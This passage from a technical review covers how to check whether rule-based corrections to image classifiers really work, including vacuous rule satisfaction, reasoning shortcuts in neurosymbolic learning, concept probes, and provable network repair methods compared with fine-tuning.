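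The rule was true of every item in the data, yet after training the model never predicted blue. The same happened with "if circle, then blue", and this time the model also got shapes wrong, although it had labels for them. He et al. call this tendency implication bias and attribute it to most items being neither blue nor circles. They add that it may do no harm if the set of rules is complete, there are enough labels and the training method is robust. A user who adds one rule to an existing network probably can't count on having a complete set.

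Their remedy is to give less weight to inputs where the rule's loss is already low, or to leave them out. They tested it on pictures arranged into sums, where the rules were the addition table and each class had one labelled picture. When CIFAR-10 photographs replaced the digits, accuracy was 19.0% with the ordinary formula and 85.8% with the low-loss inputs left out. The differences were small on a task with less informative rules, such as "if shark, then fish". With ten labels per class, the model scored 44.5% with the ordinary formula, 45.2% with no rules and 45.6% with the remedy.

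This method assumes that a low loss means the rule is irrelevant or already satisfied. It removes the many irrelevant inputs but doesn't help with an input like the quagga. When a = 0.97 and c = 0.05, the loss is high, so the input is kept and training still pushes about equally on both parts of the rule.

### Recording how a rule is satisfied

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) try to separate the two ways of satisfying a rule. They rewrite "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q" and give each half a weight, with the two weights adding up to 1. The penalty for breaking the rule is the weighted sum of the penalties for the two halves. Training adjusts these weights, called dual variables, along with the network. The weights then indicate which half satisfies the rule for a given input.

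To test this, they removed the labels from all the sixes in MNIST and instead supplied the rule that if a picture turned by 180 degrees is a 9, the original is a 6. The table gives percentages for the test pictures. The middle three columns cover only sixes.

| Training method | Rule satisfied | Turned picture not classed as 9 | Original classed as 6 | Accuracy on all digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
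| No rule | 27.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 89.4 |
| DL2, an earlier way of turning rules into a loss | 91.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 89.3 |
| Semantic loss | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 85.5 |
| Dual variables | 98.9 | 49.7 | 97.7 | 98.8 |

DL2 more than tripled the rule's satisfaction, but the model still did not recognise a single six. It had only learned to stop classing upside-down sixes as nines. With dual variables, satisfaction was little higher than with semantic loss, but the model recognised nearly all the sixes. The condition was still true less often than without the rule, as the model classed about 50% of the upside-down sixes as nines, down from about 73%.

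Nothing in the method favours making the consequence true over making the condition false. Training minimises the loss, so the weights drift towards whichever is easier. The method probably worked here because the training data still included labelled nines, so the loss would have risen if the model had stopped recognising the shape of a 9. If so, the method relies on other data to stop training from making the condition false. Li and colleagues also treat every rule as one that should hold exactly, and say that more work is needed to find out when this is effective.

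### Logic programs as matrices

A later comparison casts doubt on how reliable dual variables are. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, repeated the test with the sixes and added a mirror image of it, with the nines unlabelled. They used 10,000 training examples and went through them five times. These are percentages for the unlabelled digit:

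| Method | Sixes: condition false | Sixes: recognised | Nines: condition false | Nines: recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6 | 7.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Dual variables | 96.9 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog, which uses probabilistic grammars | 35.0 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 96.2 |
| Takemura and Inoue's matrix method | 77.7 | 92.3 | 97.9 | 65.6 |

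The model trained with dual variables recognised 97.7% of sixes in the original experiment but none here. The set-ups differ, so this does not refute Li and colleagues, but it suggests that their result depends on details of the training. Logic Tensor Networks, the framework behind the quagga experiment, satisfied the rule almost entirely by making its condition false. Accuracy on all digits also fell, from 88.4% with no rule to 60.5%, so the rule did considerable damage elsewhere.

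In this experiment, the unlabelled pictures to which the rule applied all showed the missing digit. So restricting a rule to the inputs it is meant to cover, as Badreddine and colleagues' framework allows, is not enough to prevent vacuous satisfaction.

The matrix method writes rules as a grid of numbers, with columns for each statement and its negation. Each statement about a picture takes its truth value from one network output. When a rule is broken, a "violation" statement becomes true, and training pushes it back towards false. For a single if-then rule whose condition has truth value a and whose consequence has truth value c, the violation is a − c when a is greater than c, and 0 otherwise. Training therefore pushes a down and c up equally hard, and an uncertain condition is no longer pushed harder.

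Takemura and Inoue explain their results differently. They say each output has to be nearly definite, so the network can satisfy the rule only by actually classifying the digit. This explanation can't be complete, since classifying the turned picture as a 4 is just as definite. NeurASP, another system that ties each statement to a particular output, recognised no sixes, and Takemura and Inoue accept that tying statements to outputs is not sufficient by itself. Their method assumes that the rules can be written out case by case without variables, and they have tested it only on small digit tasks.

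The results for the nines also show why the condition score alone can mislead. DeepStochLog made the condition false for 99.0% of the nines but still recognised 96.2% of them.

### What happened to the quagga's colour

The reported scores show that the consequence changed for the one quagga picture, and that the probes still detected a striped equid there. The black-and-white score is less certain, but the published figures limit what it could have been before retraining. One of the four factors in a picture's shortfall is 1 minus the black-and-white score, so the shortfall cannot exceed that factor. Since initial satisfaction was 0.09, the black-and-white score must have averaged at most 0.09 over the pictures used, or at most about 0.17 if p was 2. The figures give no comparable limit after retraining, because a fall in any of the four factors would have raised satisfaction.

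The formula would not have protected the colour score either. For a picture with a shortfall of 0.91, the slopes for all four factors are between 0.91 and 1 in size, so training pushes on the colour score about as hard as on the zebra score. The equid and stripe scores still stayed high on the quagga, perhaps because retraining mostly changed weights after the layer that the probes read. If it changed only those weights and left the probes unchanged, the colour score could not have changed. But *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* assumes that every mapping from the network to a concept can be learned, and does not report which weights changed. The requirement that "black and white" and "colourful" exclude each other does not determine the colour score, because a network that scored the quagga as black and white and not colourful would meet it.

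### Testing the two parts separately

To detect vacuous satisfaction, a person should confirm that the condition is true of each picture, then report the model's condition and consequence scores separately on those pictures, before and after retraining. If the condition scores stay level and the consequence scores rise, the rule became true in the intended way. If the condition scores fall, the gain is at least partly vacuous. When the condition has several parts, as in the zebra rule, each part needs its own score, because a change in the colour score alone can make the whole condition false.

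Unchanged scores don't guarantee that a concept still means what it did before, because satisfying constraints does not necessarily identify the intended interpretation (*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, 2026).

To get a single figure, a user can recalculate satisfaction from the old condition scores and the new consequence scores, which removes any gain that came from weakening the condition. In Li and colleagues' experiment, taking the old scores from the model trained without the rule lowers DL2's satisfaction from 91.3% to 27.4%, the same as that model's. With dual variables, satisfaction is still at least 97.7%.

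## Satisfying a rule after its concepts have changed meaning

A network takes a reasoning shortcut when it satisfies a rule using internal concepts that do not mean what the rule's author meant. For example, after retraining, the network might give high "striped" scores to animals with brown fur, and the zebra rule would then be about brown horses.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* defines this formally for networks that first read concepts off an input and then compute an answer from them by a fixed rule. Let g be the true concept values, α(g) the values that the network reads, and β the rule that turns concept values into an answer. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if the network is able to learn it and

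- α(g) differs from g for at least one combination of concept values, and
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

In plain words, the network misreads something, but still gets every training answer right. (The full definition also covers networks that spread their confidence over several readings.)

### Four digits and two sums

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) give a small example in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. A network receives images of the digits 0 to 3, one at a time, and assigns each digit a value from 0 to 3. It learns only from the sums of pairs, without labels for individual digits. The training data contain only two kinds of pair, a 0 with a 3 and a 1 with a 2, both labelled 3.

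The network can read 0 as any of the four values, as long as its values for 0 and 3 add up to 3. The same goes for 1 and 2, so 4 × 4 = 16 assignments of meaning fit the training sums, and 15 of them are wrong. Seven of the wrong ones rearrange the values, for instance by swapping 1 and 2. The other eight give different digits the same value, for instance by reading 0 and 1 both as 1, and 2 and 3 both as 2. Takemura and colleagues require each digit to have its own value, which rules out these eight but leaves the seven wrong rearrangements.

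All 16 networks get every training sum right. But given a 0 and a 1, the network that swaps 1 and 2 answers 0 + 2 = 2, and the merging network answers 1 + 1 = 2. The right answer is 1. Further sums in the training data remove some of the wrong assignments:

| Training sums | Assignments that fit | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3 | 16 | 15 |
| The same, with 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 | 3 |
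| The same, with 0 + 1 = 1 instead | 2 | 1 |
| All four sums | 1 | 0 |

The sum 1 + 1 = 2 forces the network to read 1 correctly, and therefore 2 as well, but 0 and 3 remain as ambiguous as before. Even a million more pictures of the original two pairs would not reduce the ambiguity.

A concept label can rule out assignments, just as a sum can. Labelling a 1 as a 1 leaves two of the eight assignments that keep the digits distinct. (The paper's introduction says four, but its worked example gives two.) Labelling a 0 as well leaves only one.

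### Where the ambiguity comes from

A network can satisfy a rule while confusing two concepts if the rule treats them the same way. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights, and vice versa, will always stop when it should. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes how an ambulance that reused these concepts could drive on with people in the road, because it may cross red lights in an emergency and would take the people for red lights.

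The number of shortcuts grows quickly with the number of situations that lead to the same answer. Suppose the car must stop in three situations, when there is a pedestrian, a red light, or both. If the network reads the whole scene at once, it can read each situation as any of the three and still stop correctly, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings, 26 of them wrong. If the car may go only when there is also a green light, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and 7⁷ = 823,543 readings fit. These counts assume that every combination appears in the training data, so a larger dataset would not help.

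The zebra rule has this kind of symmetry. It multiplies the "equid" and "stripe" scores, so swapping the two concepts doesn't change how well the rule is satisfied.

Symmetries can be easy to miss. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* recommends training on several tasks at once, and gives the example of a network that must output both the sum and the product of two digits. It says that only the correct reading of the digits fits the training pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2. But a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets 9 and 20, because neither addition nor multiplication depends on order. Swapping 3 and 2 also fits, as does making both swaps, so three wrong readings remain.

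A rule can also fit more than one reading of its concepts even when swapping any two of the concepts would break it. Takemura and colleagues consider three outputs where each must be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. The intended reading is 0, 1, 2, and swapping any two values breaks the rule, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also fit. They prove that a reading can be unique only if no such swap is possible, and leave open which conditions would guarantee a unique reading.

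The number of shortcuts also depends on how the network reads its input. If the task is to tell whether two bits differ, a network that reads both bits together has 15 shortcuts. A network that must read each bit separately and in the same way has only one, which swaps 0 and 1.

All these examples assume that nobody labels the concepts. The probes in the quagga experiment, however, learned from labelled pictures, so they presumably started out with roughly the right meanings. The theory shows that a satisfaction score does little to preserve those meanings, though it doesn't predict that retraining would scramble them.

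### A few labelled examples per concept

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the answers. This can be expensive. In the worst case, every combination of concepts needs labels, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misidentify the concepts in the others.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) try to manage with very few labels. Their network turns each picture into a list of numbers, treated as a point in space. For each concept, they average the points of its labelled pictures to get a prototype. A new picture's score for a concept depends on how close its point is to that concept's prototype compared with the other prototypes. They train the network to satisfy the rules using these scores, so the labelled pictures also influence what it learns from the unlabelled ones.

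Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested the method on two artificial tasks with one labelled picture per concept class. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the network trains on pairs of handwritten digits labelled with their sum, and no pair mixes an even digit with an odd one. Kand-Logic uses patterns of coloured shapes. The table gives concept accuracy for Logic Tensor Networks. For the middle column, they first trained an ordinary network on the labelled pictures and more than 150 altered copies of them.

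| Task | No concept labels | Ordinary network, trained on the labels first | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 13% | 51% | 95% |
| Kand-Logic | 36% | 90% | 91% |

On Kand-Logic, nearly all of the gain seems to come from the labels rather than the prototypes. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the prototypes clearly helped, giving an F1 score of 0.95 for the concepts, but two older remedies combined did just as well, at 0.98. Used alone, labelling every 4 and 9 in the dataset gave only 0.12, and adding a term that encourages the network to use all its concepts gave 0.55. The main advantage of the prototypes is that they needed only ten labelled pictures.

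The third task, BDD-OIA, uses real photographs from a car's dashboard. The network learns which actions the driver may take, and the concepts are 21 possible reasons, such as a red light. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 pictures with all 21 concepts. With DeepProbLog, a system that combines networks with probabilistic logic, the F1 score for the concepts rose from 0.08 to 0.16. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and even 0.16 means the network got most of the concepts wrong. However, the network merged concepts less often, as a measure of merging, where 0 is best, fell from 0.82 to 0.35.

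A user also can't skip the concepts that are hard to label. With Logic Tensor Networks on Kand-Logic, the F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.64 when one concept had no labelled examples, and to 0.41 when two had none. For the zebra rule, this suggests that "black and white" needs labelled examples as much as "striped" does.

### Searching among the valid readings

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prototypes but changes how the rules enter training. Before training, the method stores concept assignments that obey the rules. For a pair of digits labelled 10, these include 1 and 9, and 2 and 8. The method keeps several of these assignments as candidates, gives more weight to the ones that fit the prototypes, and trains the network towards their weighted average. During training, it also tries other valid assignments. The user no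 longer has to design a new loss for each set of rules.

They ran each method from ten random starts. The two methods that use prototypes also had one labelled picture per concept, plus altered copies. The table gives average percentages. In the Sudoku task, the network receives a 4 × 4 board of handwritten digits and learns only whether the board is valid.

| Method | MNIST-EvenOdd: digits right | Sudoku: digits right | Sudoku: boards right |
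|---|---|---|---|
| Search without labelled pictures | 27.3 | 31.8 | 75.8 |
| Prototypes with semantic loss | 85.4 | 98.8 | 91.2 |
| Prototypes with search | 96.4 | 98.6 | 89.8 |

The network in the first row judged three quarters of the boards correctly while misreading more than two thirds of the digits, so the final answers can be misleading. A valid Sudoku board stays valid if its digits are swapped consistently, so a network can judge boards without knowing which digit is which.

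The second row suggests that the original prototype method can be unreliable. Andolfi and Giunchiglia reported 98% on MNIST-EvenOdd, but Galván-López and colleagues got 85.4% with the same loss. Their standard deviation was 17 points, which they attribute to runs that learned shortcuts. A user who corrects a network usually keeps the result of one run, so an average over ten may understate the risk of a bad result.

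It is also unclear how much of the new method's success comes from the labelled pictures. Galván-López and colleagues call removing the prototypes the most damaging change they tried. But on Sudoku, the version without them still read 90.0% of digits, while a version with prototypes but only one candidate per board read 73.0%. The search evidently matters a lot, and it depends on a good sample of valid assignments, which may be hard to get for complicated rules.

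### What remains unsolved

Galván-López and colleagues leave BDD-OIA to future work, so neither method has yet produced reliable concepts from real driving scenes. Takemura and colleagues worked on the same task but started from the rules. Their repair procedure looks for a wrong reading of the concepts that still satisfies the rules, fixes one concept output to its intended meaning, and repeats. In their version of BDD-OIA, it had to do this for all 21 outputs, so the rules contributed almost nothing to determining the concepts' meanings. They used at most eight artificial samples for the task, and real data might leave less ambiguity.

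Checking in advance whether a set of rules is safe, meaning that only the intended reading fits, is also hard. Takemura and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. In practice, their program could search for up to 10,000 wrong readings in about half a second on their largest tasks. Finding one is often enough for a user to know that the concepts need labels.

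Another way to detect shortcuts without concept labels is to train several networks and compare their concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes bears, a method that trains five to ten concept readers and encourages them to interpret the concepts differently. Where they disagree, the training data do not determine what the concept means. A user could adapt this by repeating a correction several times from the same saved weights. Agreement between the copies would be weaker evidence than disagreement, since their concepts might all have changed in the same way.

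The prototype experiments also differ from a user's situation because they test whether a network can learn the right concepts from almost nothing. A user with a rule needs to know whether concepts that were right before the correction are still right afterwards.

### Old probes, refitted probes and human labels

A probe trained before the correction is a fixed weighted sum of activations. If retraining changes the layers below it, that sum may no longer track the concept the probe was trained to detect.

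Suppose one activation carries the information about stripes. Its value is 0.8 for striped animals and 0.2 for plain ones, and the probe classifies a picture as striped when the value is above 0.5. Retraining then lowers this activation by 0.4 on every picture. Striped animals now have a value of 0.4 and plain ones −0.2, so the old probe classifies every picture as plain, and the zebra rule holds for every picture even if no zebra score has changed. But a probe refitted to the new activations could use a threshold of 0.1 and separate the two groups perfectly, so the network still distinguishes striped animals from plain ones and only the old probe is out of date.

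A user can tell these cases apart by comparing the old probe's readings, a refitted probe's readings, and labels from people who haven't seen the network's scores, all for the same pictures. Neither probe should have been trained on these pictures. If retraining also changes the probes, the old probe should be a copy saved beforehand.

| Old probe agrees with people | Refitted probe agrees with people | Likely explanation |
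|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The concept kept its meaning on these pictures |
| No | Yes | The network still carries the concept, but in a different form, and satisfaction calculated with the old probe is unreliable |
| No | No | The layer no longer carries the concept in a form that a linear probe can read, or the new probe had too few examples |
| Yes | No | The refitting failed, probably because of too few or unrepresentative pictures |

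If the two probes' outputs match each other but not people's judgements, the fault may have existed before the correction. Both probes could be measuring the colour of the whole photograph instead of the colour of the animal's coat. Running the old probe on a saved copy of the original network would settle this, because the same mistakes should appear there if the fault came first.

For the case in the second row of the table, the user should recalculate satisfaction with the human labels as the condition and the network's zebra score as the consequence. Replacing the old probe with the new one isn't enough. Retraining raised satisfaction as the old probe measured it, so the network may never have learned to lower the zebra score for real striped equids.

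Refitting a probe can also fail when a network has merged two concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* discusses a similar method, which renames a network's concepts after training by matching them to labels. Renaming works if the network consistently labels 4s as "8" and 8s as "4", but it can't separate them if the network labels both as "4". A refitted probe might separate them, but only if the layer it reads still represents them differently.

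### Asking the network about its own concepts

In Wagner and d'Avila Garcez's method, the user queries the network in logic after each round of retraining, which might catch a shortcut. But its answers depend on the same concepts whose meanings may have changed.

If a user asks the network that swaps 1 and 2 whether two 1s always make 2, it finds the pictures it classifies as 1, which are really 2s, adds 1 and 1, and gets 2. The statement comes out fully true, as does every other general law of addition, because the network adds correctly and its only error is in labelling the pictures. A user could ask hundreds of such questions without finding the fault.

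Queries work better when the user knows something about the pictures. If the network that classifies both 0 and 1 as 1 were queried for pictures of a 0, it would find none, and anyone who knew that the collection contained zeros would notice. To catch the swap, the user could supply a label, either by asking about a particular picture of a 1 or by comparing the network's answer for a 0 and a 1 with the true sum.

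For the zebra rule, the user could test the probes on ImageNet's labelled photographs of tigers, which are striped and mostly orange and which the rule doesn't cover. The user could check, before and after retraining, whether the probes score these photographs as striped and not black and white. If the network had started to treat brown coats as black and white, that score would probably fall for tigers too. The user should select the photographs by ImageNet's labels rather than by the network's own tiger output, because otherwise the query could miss a change that affected both that output and the probes.

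## Whether the correction reaches cases the rule was not trained on

A correction can leave every concept intact and still work only on the pictures used in retraining. A user can check for this by testing the model on other pictures, but what the result shows depends on how those pictures relate to the rule. The table lists four kinds of test case for the zebra rule, under which the model must not label a striped equid "zebra" unless it is black and white.

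| Test case | Example | Right zebra score | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen case: the condition is true and the picture resembles those used in retraining | Another colour photograph of a mounted quagga in a museum | Low | The network memorised particular pictures |
| Unfamiliar case: the condition is true but the picture is of a different kind | A painting of a quagga | Low | The network learned something about the retraining pictures, such as their background, instead of the animal |
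| Near miss: one part of the condition is false | An ordinary zebra | As before | The network ignores that part of the condition |
| Same-purpose case: the condition is false but the user's reason for the rule applies | A quagga in a black-and-white photograph | Low | The rule's wording is too narrow |

A network that gives every picture a zebra score of 0 passes three of these tests and fails only on near misses. Testing ordinary zebras can show whether the network now rejects too much. Plain horses and tigers are near misses too, but they can't show this because their zebra scores were presumably already low.

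In same-purpose cases, a coherent change would leave the score as it was, although the user would want it lowered. This is a real possibility for quaggas, because they died out in the nineteenth century and every photograph of a living one is black and white. If the colour probe responds to the whole picture, the rule covers none of these photographs.

### Calculating a repair with a guarantee

The strongest guarantees about new inputs come from methods that calculate a repair instead of training the network towards it. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) solve for a weight change that makes a network meet a stated requirement. They also measure generalisation and drawdown. Generalisation is the rise in accuracy, in percentage points, on faulty inputs that resemble the repaired ones but were not used in the repair. Drawdown is the accuracy the network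 loses on inputs it used to handle.

In the networks Sotoudeh and Thakur mostly study, each unit passes on its weighted sum if that sum is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. A weight therefore affects both which units switch on and how much each one passes on. The switching makes it extremely hard to search for the right weights directly. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by making two copies of the network. The first stays fixed and determines which units are on. The second uses those on/off settings to calculate the output, and the repair changes one of its layers. The output then changes in direct proportion to the weight change, so the user's requirements become linear inequalities. Standard software can find the smallest change that satisfies them, or prove that no change to that layer can.

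Their worked example is a network with a single input x. For x between 0 and 1 it outputs −x, and for x between 1 and 2 it outputs −1. Suppose the user wants an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, where it is now −0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5, where it is now −1. With d₂, d₃ and d₄ for the changes to three weights, the inequalities are:

- −1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5d₂ ≤ −0.8
- −0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5d₂ + 1.5d₃ + d₄ ≤ 0

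The solution with the smallest sum of absolute changes is d₂ = 0.6, d₃ ≈ 1.13 and d₄ = 0. It makes the outputs −0.8 and −0.2, as required.

Working out the rest of the repaired network shows that, between those two points, it now outputs −1.6x below x = 1 and about 0.53x − 1 above it. The repair therefore created a jump at x = 1, from about −1.6 to about −0.47, although the user asked for nothing at that point. The original network's output was close to −1 on both sides.

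### Guarantees over a region

A second version of the method covers whole regions of infinitely many inputs. The repaired network is linear within each piece of the input space where the same units are on. If its outputs meet the limits at the corners of a piece, they also meet them everywhere inside, so the software only has to check the corners.

For the same small network, Sotoudeh and Thakur require an output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The corners are at x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the solution lowers one weight by 0.2. The output is then −0.8x up to x = 1 and 0.2x − 1 after that, which stays within the limits throughout the region.

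At x = 0.45, just outside the range the proof covers, the original network gave −0.45, which is within the limits, but the repaired network gives −0.36, which violates them. The proof is still sound, but a user who wanted the limits to hold slightly beyond that range is worse off at this point than before the repair.

This gap is much wider for rules about images. A user can specify a region of pixel values, such as every blend of two particular photographs, but can't specify "all pictures of quaggas" that way. The guarantee therefore covers only a tiny part of the cases the rule is meant to cover, and behaviour on the rest has to be tested by experiment.

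### Three tests of provable repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur began with SqueezeNet, an image classifier, and 752 photographs chosen because modern classifiers commonly get them wrong. SqueezeNet classified 18.6% of them correctly. Their method corrected it on all 752 but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same nine classes by 5.3 points. Fine-tuning (further ordinary training on a small new set) also got all 752 right but lowered that accuracy by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on its settings. The 5.3 figure is for the layer with the smallest drop, so it probably understates the loss a little. This experiment does not measure generalisation, because the photographs share no fault whose repair could carry over to others.

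The second test does include cases outside the repair. The original network read 96.5% of clean handwritten digits correctly, but only 19.5% when artificial fog covered them. For each of up to 100 digits, the repair guaranteed the right answer at every density of fog between the clean picture and the fogged one. The repaired network then had to read 10,000 other fogged digits.

| Method | Generalisation, 10 digits | Drawdown, 10 digits | Generalisation, 100 digits | Drawdown, 100 digits |
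|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable repair, middle layer | 30.7 | 1.3 | 42.9 | 2.4 |
| Provable repair, last layer | 32.1 | 5.7 | 46.0 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning, large steps | 4.2 | 56.0 | 37.7 | 31.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small steps | 27.5 | 8.3 | 60.0 | 3.2 |

With 100 digits, repairing the last layer raised accuracy on new fogged digits to 65.5%, so the network still misread about a third of them, even though it was correct on every input the repair guaranteed. Fine-tuning with 100 digits and small steps reached 79.5%, and its drawdown was only 0.8 points above that of the better repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur understate this result when they write that fine-tuning sometimes generalised slightly better at the cost of higher drawdown. Provable repair did better with only ten digits. It also has no step size to get wrong, which matters because one fine-tuning run ended up close to guessing.

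The test digits were new, but they all had the same kind of fog as the digits used in training. A test with blur or rain would have been more demanding.

In the third test, a network used five numbers describing an aircraft's situation to advise it on avoiding collisions. The repair guaranteed a safety property on ten flat, two-dimensional slices of that five-dimensional space. Outside the slices, it corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations and broke none of 5,466 previously correct points. Fine-tuning corrected 5,250 violations but broke 650 correct points. This is a very good result for provable repair, but the proof does not imply it, because the slices have no volume in five-dimensional space and so cover practically none of the situations an aircraft could meet.

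### Patches that leave distant inputs alone

A small change in weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. Fu and Li (2021) argue in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that changing even one weight can affect outputs for inputs far from the faulty one. They leave the original weights unchanged and add the output of a small patch network to the original network's output.

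In their example, a network with two inputs should give an output between 0 and 2, but at (0.9, 0.9) it gives 2.6. In the piece of input space containing that point, the network computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. The smallest sufficient correction is −(x₁ + x₂)/2, which lowers the output at that point to 1.7. A second component of the patch equals 1 inside the piece and falls steeply to 0 outside it, which switches the correction off elsewhere.

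Fu and Li prove that if the fall is steep enough, every piece that does not touch the repaired one keeps exactly the same outputs. A neighbouring piece that met the requirement still meets it, although its outputs may shift. They also prove that a patch always exists, whereas a repair confined to one layer may not.

The same guarantee limits how far the correction can spread. Fu and Li tested their patches on misread digits from the MNIST test set. The original network's accuracy on that test set was 98.0%, and the table gives its accuracy after each repair.

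| Digits repaired | Fu and Li's patches | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| 20 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 96.7% | 67.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 96.1% | 81.9% |

To the precision of these figures, the patches' apparent lead comes entirely from the digits they were built to correct. The test set has 10,000 pictures, including the repaired ones, so correcting 100 of them adds exactly one percentage point. The gains in the other rows also match the number of repaired pictures. The patches corrected no other digits, even though about 100 misread ones were left. For a user with one quagga picture, a repair like this would be close to the stored file that returns "not a zebra".

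Fu and Li's aircraft experiment is one of the few that tests near misses. The rule was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network must advise "strong right". They then checked the mirror image, an aircraft approaching from the right, where the network already gave the right advice in 79 pieces of the input space. Their patches broke none of these. Provable repair broke 4 to 8% of them in three of four runs and none in the fourth. It also reduced overall accuracy from 97.9% to between 83.1 and 89.6%. Sotoudeh and Thakur, by contrast, had reported zero drawdown on a related network. Part of the difference may be that they sampled their previously correct points in much the same way as the violations, while Fu and Li measured accuracy on all the training data.

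For large image networks, Fu and Li attach the patch to a late layer. The repair is then local in activations rather than pixels, so it could carry over to pictures that produce similar activations. After 50 repairs to a version of the classifier AlexNet, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 83.1% to 81.3%. With provable repair, it was 68.9%.

Newer methods are designed to extend the guarantee to more inputs. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that calculates bounds on a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs at once and uses them to guide the repair. Its best reported generalisation is 95.93% on full datasets and 93.16% on the entire input space. Both figures are for one type of rule, which requires a model to treat similar people consistently.

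*DeepProv* (2025) comes closer to testing unfamiliar cases. It repairs networks against attacks, which are small deliberate changes to a picture that cause mistakes. For one attack on a digit classifier, the repair raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 5.3% to 73.1%, while accuracy on normal pictures fell by 0.6 percentage points. Repairs made for one attack often helped against others, but less so as the attacks became more complex.

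### Rewriting what an image classifier relies on

Users who correct an image classifier usually want to change how it uses a feature, and a feature can occur in many classes. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*, considered a classifier that fails on vehicles in snow because it relies on the road to recognise them. They took a picture of a vehicle on a road and a copy with snow in place of the road, then calculated a small change to one layer's weights that makes the layer's output for snow features match its original output for road features.

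The design is useful because the example pictures came from one class and the tests included others. If the network has learned to treat snow as road, a correction made with pictures of one type of vehicle should also help with the rest. Rewriting the layer improved other classes too, while fine-tuning on the same few pictures mostly helped the class they came from and could harm the others. This rules out the simplest form of memorisation, but leaves open whether the network now mistakes scenes where the snow does not cover a road, such as ski slopes, for roads.

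*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) introduced CLEVR-Hans, a dataset for testing unfamiliar cases. It contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects, grouped into classes by known rules. For example, scenes in one class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training pictures but can be any colour in the test pictures. An ordinary network had an accuracy of over 99% on held-out pictures that kept the grey cubes, but about 70% once the colours varied. One of the three classes has no misleading feature. If the network classified that one perfectly, its accuracy on the other two was about 55%.

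They also tried a model that first identifies objects and their properties and then reasons about them. Users can tell this model which properties to ignore, such as the colour grey when recognising the first class. Its accuracy on the changed pictures rose from about 82% to about 91% after such feedback. A test on pictures with grey cubes would have shown almost none of this improvement, because the model was already right about them.

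Outside artificial datasets, users rarely know every misleading feature in advance. In *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2024) look for these features by extracting rules from the network. They record which of the network's pattern detectors respond to each picture, label each detector by what it responds to, and use an algorithm to find rules that predict the class. In one case, a rule identified desert roads by the sky. The user lists "sky" as undesired and "sand" as desired, and retraining pushes the detectors away from sky and towards sand. They then extract the rules again.

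Across six small sets of scenes, the share of pictures whose classification involved an undesired concept fell from 45% to 19% on average, while the rules' accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%. Undesired concepts disappeared on the easiest set, desert roads and streets, but still played a part in 47% of classifications on bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens.

Extracting rules again is a better check than a satisfaction score because it can reveal concepts the user never named. But the check is only as good as the match between the rules and the network, which Padalkar and colleagues call fidelity. Fidelity fell from 90 to 83% on average, and from 87 to 74% for the three types of room. For the rooms, the rules disagree with the corrected network on about a quarter of pictures, so they do not show what the network relies on there. Padalkar and colleagues also counted concepts on training pictures.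 They suggest that a loss of accuracy on the current data could mean a gain on pictures from other sources. This is possible, but their experiments do not test it.

### Removing one cue can strengthen another

A network that stops using one misleading cue may rely on another instead. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Zhiheng Li, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed this with pictures of cars that a network had to classify as city cars or country cars. In the training pictures, both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, usually matched the type of car. Methods that reduced reliance on the background often increased reliance on the object, and vice versa.

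A user who tested only with changed backgrounds would have concluded that the correction had worked. To catch the problem, the user needs to test with pictures in which each cue changes separately, including cues the correction did not mention. For example, the quagga user could test the network on pictures of mounted zebras in museums. If the retraining pictures of quaggas mostly showed museum specimens, a network that had stopped relying on stripes might now rely on glass cases.

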